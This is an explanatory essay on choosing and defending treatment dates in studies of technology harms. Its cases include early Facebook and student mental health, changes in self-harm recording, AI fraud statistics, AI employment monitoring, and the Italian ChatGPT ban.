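Braghieri and colleagues collected dates for 775 colleges. Earlier researchers had published the first 100. Facebook's front page listed the colleges that had recently joined, so for the other 675 they used the date of the first archived copy on which each college appeared. The archive had saved the page about every day and a half, so these dates should be within two days of the true ones on average.

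To protect colleges' privacy, the organisation that runs the survey matched Facebook's arrival dates to the responses itself and gave Braghieri and colleagues only the semester in which each college got access. If a student answered the survey in that same semester, they could not tell whether Facebook had arrived yet, so they left these students out of most of the analysis. As a check, they counted these students all as treated, then all as untreated, then all as half treated, and the results hardly changed.

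Their list of dates also ends in spring 2005, because Facebook then moved its list of colleges to a page the archive rarely saved. They assigned colleges without a listed date to autumn 2005, and dropping those colleges made little difference either. An error of a few months in the access dates is therefore unlikely to explain their findings.

#### What they found

After Facebook became available at a college, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations relative to colleges whose access had not changed, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. When they allow each group of colleges its own linear trend, the estimate is 0.077 and still statistically significant.

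The 0.085 estimate is the effect of access on all students. If Facebook affected only those who joined, the effect on them would be about 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10. The study can't separate direct effects from indirect ones, such as a student without a profile hearing less about parties.

In an event study with two-way fixed effects, the estimates after Facebook's arrival are fairly flat, but they grow over time with four newer estimators designed for staggered adoption. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that comparisons with earlier adopters bias the two-way fixed effects estimates downwards. The newer methods can follow the effect for only two semesters, because after that every group of colleges had Facebook.

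The economist Scott Cunningham argues that a researcher working a few years earlier, with the older event study, would have missed the effect. That may be true of the event study, but the significant average effect of 0.085 also comes from two-way fixed effects. The choice of estimator matters more for determining whether the harm grew than whether there was any.

#### Four groups of colleges

The result is more sensitive to which colleges are in the comparison. Dean Eckles points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2023) that the 775 dates become four groups because only the semester is known. The first group includes Harvard and other elite universities, and the last includes many community colleges.

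Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, and the gap was about as large as the estimated effect. This makes the parallel trends assumption harder to believe. Students at elite universities may also have started using other internet services sooner.

Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040 and is no longer significant. Dropping the last group also makes it insignificant. Eckles acknowledges that the fall from 0.085 to 0.059 could easily be chance, which weakens this evidence against the study. Braghieri and colleagues reply that leaving out the first group should lower the estimate anyway if the harm grows with exposure, since those students had Facebook longest.

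But the first and last groups also provide most of the useful comparisons, because for two semesters the first group had Facebook and the last didn't. Colleges that joined in neighbouring semesters provide hardly any, and uncertainty over exact dates matters most for them. The study therefore relies heavily on comparing very different students.

One analysis by Braghieri and colleagues avoids this comparison. They look at students surveyed at the same college at the same time who had been exposed to Facebook for different numbers of semesters because they started college in different years. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health. Together with the main result, this makes it plausible that early Facebook harmed mental health. It is weak evidence about today's social media, since Facebook had no news feed in 2004.

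### Smartphones and recorded self-harm

The psychologist Jean Twenge dates a turning point in American teenagers' mental health to around 2012, when about half of Americans owned a smartphone. Researchers can't test this date the way they tested Facebook's, because smartphones didn't reach schools one at a time. Eckles complains that much of the evidence on technology and mental health consists of national trends with a vertical line at the date when a technology appeared, or became common enough by some loose standard.

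Such a graph is misleading if people changed how they recorded the harm at about the same time. In 2011, US health officials recommended that doctors screen teenage girls for depression every year, and hospitals later changed how they code self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital visits in New Jersey and concluded that changes in screening and coding account for much of the recorded rise in suicide-related visits by young people.

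The number of recorded cases is the true number multiplied by the share that someone records:

| | Before | Better recording only | More self-harm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who harm themselves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Share recorded | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded cases | 400 | 600 | 440 | 660 |
| Change | | +50% | +10% | +65% |

In this invented example, a researcher who sees only the recorded cases in the last column would estimate that self-harm rose by 65%, when it really rose by 10%.

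Most of the usual checks would not catch the error. If recording was stable before the new rule, there is no pre-trend, and tests using placebo dates in earlier years find no effect. A comparison group helps only if the rule affects it equally. Boys would be a poor comparison for girls here, because the 2011 recommendation was about girls. If doctors start screening gradually, the recorded share also rises gradually, say from 40% to 45% and then 50%. We would expect the same pattern from the gradual spread of smartphones.

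Surveys can have the same problem. In 2008, the student survey behind the Facebook study changed its question about severe depression, which caused a clear break in the answers. Someone searching that series for the start of a mental health crisis could have settled on 2008. Braghieri and colleagues allow for the new wording when they estimate that severe depression among students rose by about 12 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. Any such adjustment can also hide a real change in that year, because the change would look like part of the break.

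Definitions have also changed for road deaths. According to Barrios and colleagues, the US crash database began to classify drunk-driving accidents differently in 2008, and results for such accidents depend on which years a researcher includes. The change can't have created a false break in Anderson and Davis's main estimates, which start in 2012, but it falls within their placebo period, 2005 to 2009.

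Changes in recording can't explain all of the apparent decline in young people's mental health. Braghieri and colleagues cite a national survey in which the share of 18-to-23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Suicides also rose, and a screening rule for depression does not change how many people die. The hospital evidence therefore weakens one reason for choosing 2012, but it does not show that teenagers' mental health didn't get worse. A real decline around that year would not show that smartphones caused it, either.

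### Fraud, cyberattacks and fake sexual images made with AI

Statistics on AI misuse are especially vulnerable to this error. A case appears in them only if a victim notices the harm and reports it, and someone then recognises that AI was involved. The rates of noticing, reporting and recognition can each change even if the amount of misuse does not.

Suppose a new voice-cloning tool comes out in March, when a police force is receiving 100 fraud reports a month that mention AI. In May the force adds a question about AI to its form, and the number rises to 150, although there is no more fraud. If a researcher uses March as the treatment date and compares the 12 months from then with the previous 12, the monthly average rises from 100 to (2 × 100 + 10 × 150) / 12 ≈ 142, so the tool appears to have increased AI fraud by 42%.

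Using May as the treatment date raises the estimate to 50% and shows that the figures were flat in March and April. This suggests that the form was the cause, although the pattern would be the same if criminals had needed two months to learn the tool.

A release can also change reporting directly. When a new voice-cloning tool is in the news, more people realise that the "grandson" who phoned for money was a recording. Reports then rise just after the release, and rise more in places with more news coverage, even if the number of scams is constant. The release causes this rise by increasing awareness rather than fraud.

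A new law can create a false start date for harm from fake sexual images. Where making such an image of someone is not a crime, police may have no category for it, so the recorded number is close to zero. The count starts to rise once a law creates the offence. Legislators often act because a technology has become widely available, so the law is likely to follow a release, and the effects of the two on the count will be hard to separate. A website can cause a similar jump by adding a button for reporting fake images or software that detects them.

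Cybersecurity statistics mix up flaws, attacks and discoveries. The software flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found in 2026 already existed, so a count of newly reported flaws would have made software look much more dangerous while people were making it safer. Counts of attacks measure harm more closely, but they also rise when a government requires companies to disclose break-ins.

Poorer detection can also hide real harm. If there are 1,000 AI scams a month and victims recognise one in five, the statistics show 200. If a new model with better voices doubles the number of scams but victims recognise only one in ten, the statistics still show 200, and a study would find that the model had no effect.

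A researcher can solve part of the problem by drawing a random sample of the original reports from before and after the release, removing the dates, and having people classify every report by the same definition. This corrects for a new question on a form or a new legal category if the older reports contain enough detail. It can't recover cases that victims never noticed or reported. For those she needs an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone recognising AI, such as bank customers' total losses to fraud of every kind.

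## How should a researcher choose and defend a date?

Many dating errors come from adopting ChatGPT's release as the treatment date without asking how long the harm would take to appear. A researcher can avoid most of them by working through eight steps in order, and finishing the first seven before she looks at the outcome:

1. State the harm and the effect you want. Vacancies and headcount can start to fall many months apart, and the effect of availability differs from the effect of use.
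2. Write down each step between the release and the harm, with a shortest, likeliest and longest lag.
3. Choose the kind of date that fits this path: release, usable access, adoption or capability.
4. Check in usage data that the exposed group began to use AI around then, and that the comparison group did not.
5. Fix a main date and a range of rival dates, using the shortest and longest lags.
6. Choose the shape of the effect. A step suits a tool that an employer switches on for everyone, and a ramp suits gradual adoption.
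7. List the other events that fall in the same period, and plan a comparison that could separate each one from AI.
8. Report the estimate for every date in the range, with placebo ranks and bounds for the main one.

The usage data should cover the people in the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of US adults used language models at work by mid-2025, but a researcher studying accountants would need to know when accountants started. A yes-or-no measure of AI use can also miss the change that matters. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The month when each employee first tried a chatbot would be a poor guide to when agents began doing that much work.

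### An invented case: staff who answer customers' emails

Suppose a trade union wants to know whether AI has reduced the number of junior staff who answer customers' emails. A researcher has quarterly headcounts from 2022 to 2025 and compares these staff with junior repair technicians at the same firms. The union cares about jobs at all firms, whether or not they use AI, so the researcher wants to estimate the effect of AI being available.

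Firms would hesitate to paste customers' emails into a consumer chatbot, so she starts from the launch of ChatGPT Enterprise in the third quarter of 2023 and adds the lags:

| | Shortest | Likeliest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the tool and connects it to its email system | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
| Managers stop replacing some of the staff who leave | 0 quarters | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |
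| Headcount starts to fall | Q4 2023 | Q2 2024 | Q1 2025 |

She counts use as having taken off once AI drafts a tenth of replies. Records from a sample of the firms show that AI drafted 4% of replies in the first quarter of 2024 and 11% in the second, while the technicians hardly used it. This supports the second quarter of 2024 as the main date. If use had taken off only in 2025, she would have moved the main date before opening the headcount data.

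She expects a gradual fall that levels off once most firms have the tool. Neither a step nor a straight ramp would fit that shape, so her main estimate will be the average gap in 2025 minus the average gap before the treatment date. Some firms planned to move email work abroad in early 2025, so she will also repeat the analysis for firms with no foreign offices.

Now she looks at the outcome. Employment of email staff relative to technicians is level until early 2024, then falls by 1, 2 and 3% over the next three quarters. In 2025 it is 6% down at all firms together and 4% down at those without foreign offices. (The estimates below leave out random noise, but the 95% intervals allow for independent quarterly noise with a standard deviation of 3 points.)

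| Treatment date | All firms: average since the date | No foreign offices: average since the date | No foreign offices: average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | −3.3 | −2.4 (−5.4 to +0.5) | −4.0 |
| Q1 2024 | −3.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to +0.2) | −4.0 |
| Q2 2024 (main) | −4.3 | −3.1 (−6.1 to −0.2) | −4.0 |
| Q3 2024 | −4.7 | −3.4 (−6.4 to −0.4) | −3.9 |
| Q4 2024 | −5.1 | −3.5 (−6.7 to −0.4) | −3.7 |
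| Q1 2025 | −5.5 | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.1) | −3.5 |

She can report that employment of email staff relative to technicians was about 4% lower in 2025 than it would otherwise have been, and that this estimate hardly depends on the treatment date. The other 2 points of the fall at all firms probably came from moving work abroad rather than from AI, unless AI made that move easier.

If she had counted everything from the first quarter of 2023 as treated, because ChatGPT came out just before it, she would probably have reported no effect. The average for firms without foreign offices would have been −1.8, with an interval from −5.2 to +1.6.

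### When the date changes the answer

If changing the date changes only the precision of the estimate, the conclusion should stay the same. In the email case, two of the six intervals for the average effect since the treatment date include zero, but they overlap almost entirely with the other four, so it would be wrong to write that the effect disappears with an early date. Estimates can also lose significance when the date is very late, because few periods remain after treatment.

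If the size of the estimate changes with the date, the researcher should first check whether she is still measuring the same thing. The average since the date goes from −2.4 to −3.5, as we would expect when an effect builds gradually. The average for 2025 is more stable because it always covers the same four quarters. If the estimates still differ after this check, she should report a range. A range from −1% to −8% supports the claim that jobs disappeared, but it is of little use to a government that wants to know how many people need retraining.

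If the estimated effect changes sign depending on the date, the researcher can't say whether AI did harm unless she can rule out some of the dates on other grounds, such as usage data. Quarterly estimates may suggest why the sign changes. For example, firms may have cut too many jobs at first and then rehired. But she would have found this explanation after seeing the results, so she needs new data to test it.

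### Does a range of dates invite selective reporting?

One objection is that six dates give a researcher six chances to find what she wants. If AI had no effect in the email case and she reported only the most striking of the six averages since the date, she would get a statistically significant result about 15% of the time instead of 5%. The rate would be 26% if the six estimates were independent, but it is lower because they overlap heavily.

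Fixing the main date and the range beforehand removes most of this freedom. The test at the main date keeps its 5% error rate, and readers can see the other five estimates. The researcher could still choose a convenient range, so the range should follow from written lags. The ALEKS study's four dates spanned only nine months, too narrow a range to show when the fall began.

A researcher can prove that she made these choices first by preregistering them, which means filing a dated plan in a public registry. This is easy for experimenters because they create the treatment themselves. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), for example, includes two preregistered laboratory experiments on learning with language models.

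Preregistration is less convincing for data that already exist. Anyone planning a study of young Americans' jobs has probably seen a graph in which employment falls after 2022, so the date they preregister may still reflect what they saw. It is better to preregister an analysis of data that nobody has yet, such as the next four quarters, or of a country that nobody has studied.

Researchers can also show every reasonable version of an analysis at once. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson call this a specification curve. It sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. In the email case, six dates, two sets of firms and two ways of averaging give 24 estimates, all negative. All 24 come from the same headcounts, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Half also include the firms that moved work abroad, which makes the effect of AI look larger. A specification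 curve can expose a result that depends on one unusual choice, but it can't correct an error that most of the versions share.

### Monitoring with a plan fixed in advance

In March 2026 Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a framework for tracking AI's effect on US jobs. They wanted to settle the method before large effects appeared, and they plan to repeat the analysis as new data arrive. Their main outcome is unemployment, because a fall in vacancies for one job may be offset by a rise in another. They compare workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs with the 30% whose tasks rarely or never appear in Claude's usage data.

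The gap in unemployment between the two groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. They say a doubling of unemployment in exposed jobs, from 3% to 6%, should be visible.

The treatment date affects how soon a rise in unemployment would be visible. The one-point threshold applies to the average since ChatGPT's release. Suppose unemployment in exposed jobs had doubled in January 2026, rising by three points. Because the average would also include 37 earlier months with no effect, it would not reach one point until mid-2027 (3 × 18.5 / 55.5 = 1). The monthly estimates could reveal such a jump much sooner, but a monitoring plan should also include later treatment dates or a separate average for each year.

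Their results for young workers show the same dilution. The rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds start jobs in exposed occupations visibly diverges from the rate for unexposed ones only in 2024. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed occupations is 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

Massenkoff and McCrory also plan to add new usage data to their exposure scores. This keeps the scores current, but it can move occupations from one group to the other, which could change the gap without anyone losing a job. Publishing each update with both the old and the new scores would show how large this effect is.

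McCrory updated the comparison in mid-2026 and reached the same conclusion, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also put a 12-month limit on his view that AI is not yet replacing workers, which is useful when a technology changes this fast.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people, because finding work takes longer. Anthropic's study reached a different conclusion from nearly the same starting point, so the date is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The exposure measures may explain it, since Kaymak's reflects what AI can do and Anthropic's also requires that people use it.

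In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no break in the trend of unemployment claims at any level of exposure to AI. They tried several exposure scores, and cut-offs for high exposure from the top 25% of claims to the top 1%, but used only one treatment date, ChatGPT's release. Trying several dates would have been just as useful.

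*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids choosing a start date because researchers don't agree on one. It compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, because recent graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The comparison is a sensible way to test whether 2026 was unusual, but it can't measure AI's total effect because the baseline includes any harm from 2023 to 2025.

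### Checking the data again and again

Testing the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, even when the treatment date is correct. An ordinary p-value is valid for a single test whose timing was fixed in advance. If a researcher tests the growing data ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, her chance of a false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the threshold by it, so that each of ten tests needs a p-value below 0.5%.

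van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, developed tests that remain valid however often she looks. They work like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In a simple version, she starts with a stake of 1 and ranks each new month's gap among all the months so far. If nothing has changed, the new month is equally likely to take any rank, so it has at most a 25% chance of being among the lowest 25%. She triples the stake if it is, and divides it by three if it isn't.

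If there is no effect, the expected multiplier is at most 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. Three low months in a row would raise the stake to 27, and she could report an effect straight away.

The method has slightly less power than a single test at a fixed time. It also assumes that, without an effect, every order of the months is equally likely. Employment gaps usually violate this assumption because one low month tends to follow another. Van Meer and Koning reduce the problem by treating neighbouring months as a block, but the researcher then has to wait longer for an answer. The researcher still has to choose the treatment date before seeing the outcomes, because the guarantee doesn't hold for a date picked after a run of low months has appeared.

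### Experiments and staged launches

Some study designs provide a treatment date that needs little defence. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in January 2024 in which Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group among 5,940 new customer service agents. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have moved in parallel without the tool. The company also knows the exact day access began. But Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone after four weeks, which ended the comparison. It did the same in August with a more autonomous system, in a 17-day trial of 647 workers, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026).

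Companies also launch products to some users before others. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies an online job platform that offered an AI tool for writing cover letters to only some workers. Before the launch, letters from workers with and without access had followed similar trends. Afterwards, workers with access tailored their letters more closely to the job. Many of them didn't use the tool, or used it for only some applications, so the paper treats the effect of access as a lower limit on the effect of use.

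### Outages and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

An outage gives researchers a start and an end, often to the minute. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, particularly in companies with fresh news. The fall was roughly 10% of average volume, according to Singapore Management University, where the research took place. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found a 5.6% fall in trading by private investors. Because there have been many outages, unrelated news should mostly average out. Outages may not be entirely random, though, since heavy demand can cause them.

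A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy on 31 March 2023 and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Two teams studied the effects on programmers using GitHub, a site for sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the first results, which *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced with a larger analysis. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period.

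| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2 working days before and after | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Outcome | Releasing software that day | Any coding output that day | Number of code contributions |
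| Main result | About −50%, for users with an employer or other affiliation | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Less experienced users | | +1.9 points, from 23% (p < 0.1) | −15.2% |

The 50% fall is weak evidence because it appears in only one of four outcomes and had disappeared by the third working day. The disagreement between the two later studies is more serious, because they find opposite effects on less experienced programmers even though nobody disputes the date.

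Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer period, but their own weekly estimates make that doubtful. They find a 7.9% fall across all users in the first week of the ban, while Kreitmeir and Raschky find no overall change over nearly the same days. The two studies also measure different outcomes. Kreitmeir and Raschky measure whether a programmer is active, so someone who makes five contributions instead of eight still counts as active. But they get broadly similar results when they use counts, so the choice of users and comparison countries may matter more.

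The end of the ban provides a useful check. Contributions returned to within 1% of their earlier level, and an unrelated shock would have had to start and stop in the same weeks to produce that pattern. Comments and code reviews are harder to explain, because they didn't fall significantly during the ban but were 9.6% above their earlier level after it. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that regaining ChatGPT freed up time, but programmers already had the same tool before the ban.

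Many Italians also bypassed the block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, and in the use of Tor, an anonymity network. Both studies therefore probably underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

### Why a short interruption can't measure a slow harm

If AI caused the 20% cut in hiring from the earlier headcount example, headcount would be 5% lower after a year but only about 0.4% lower (5% / 13) after four weeks. The 95% interval around Bonabi and colleagues' main estimate extends about 4 points in each direction, so a study with similar precision would not detect a loss that small. Removing a tool for four weeks wouldn't restore the lost jobs either, because a manager who expects the tool back has no reason to hire.

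When relying on AI erodes people's skills, an interruption in access can make that harm look like a benefit. Suppose a programmer would produce 100 units of work a month if AI had never existed, and produces 110 with it. After a year of relying on AI, she has lost enough skill that she would produce only 95 without it. A ban then lowers her output from 110 to 95, and a researcher might conclude that AI adds 15 units. It actually adds 10, and the other 5 reflect the skill she lost.

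The 15.2% fall among new programmers in Italy could be a mixture of this kind. Bonabi and colleagues mention over-reliance as a possible reason, and these programmers had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban. Diary studies have the same limitation. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers through four days without language models and found gaps in how they worked. We can't tell from those gaps whether the workers could have done the same work before they had the tools.

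To measure lost skills or jobs, a researcher needs people who go without the tool for as long as the harm takes to develop. An employer could arrange this by randomly choosing which offices get a new system now and which get it in 18 months. The employer would have to accept the drawbacks of waiting, and Alibaba waited only four weeks.
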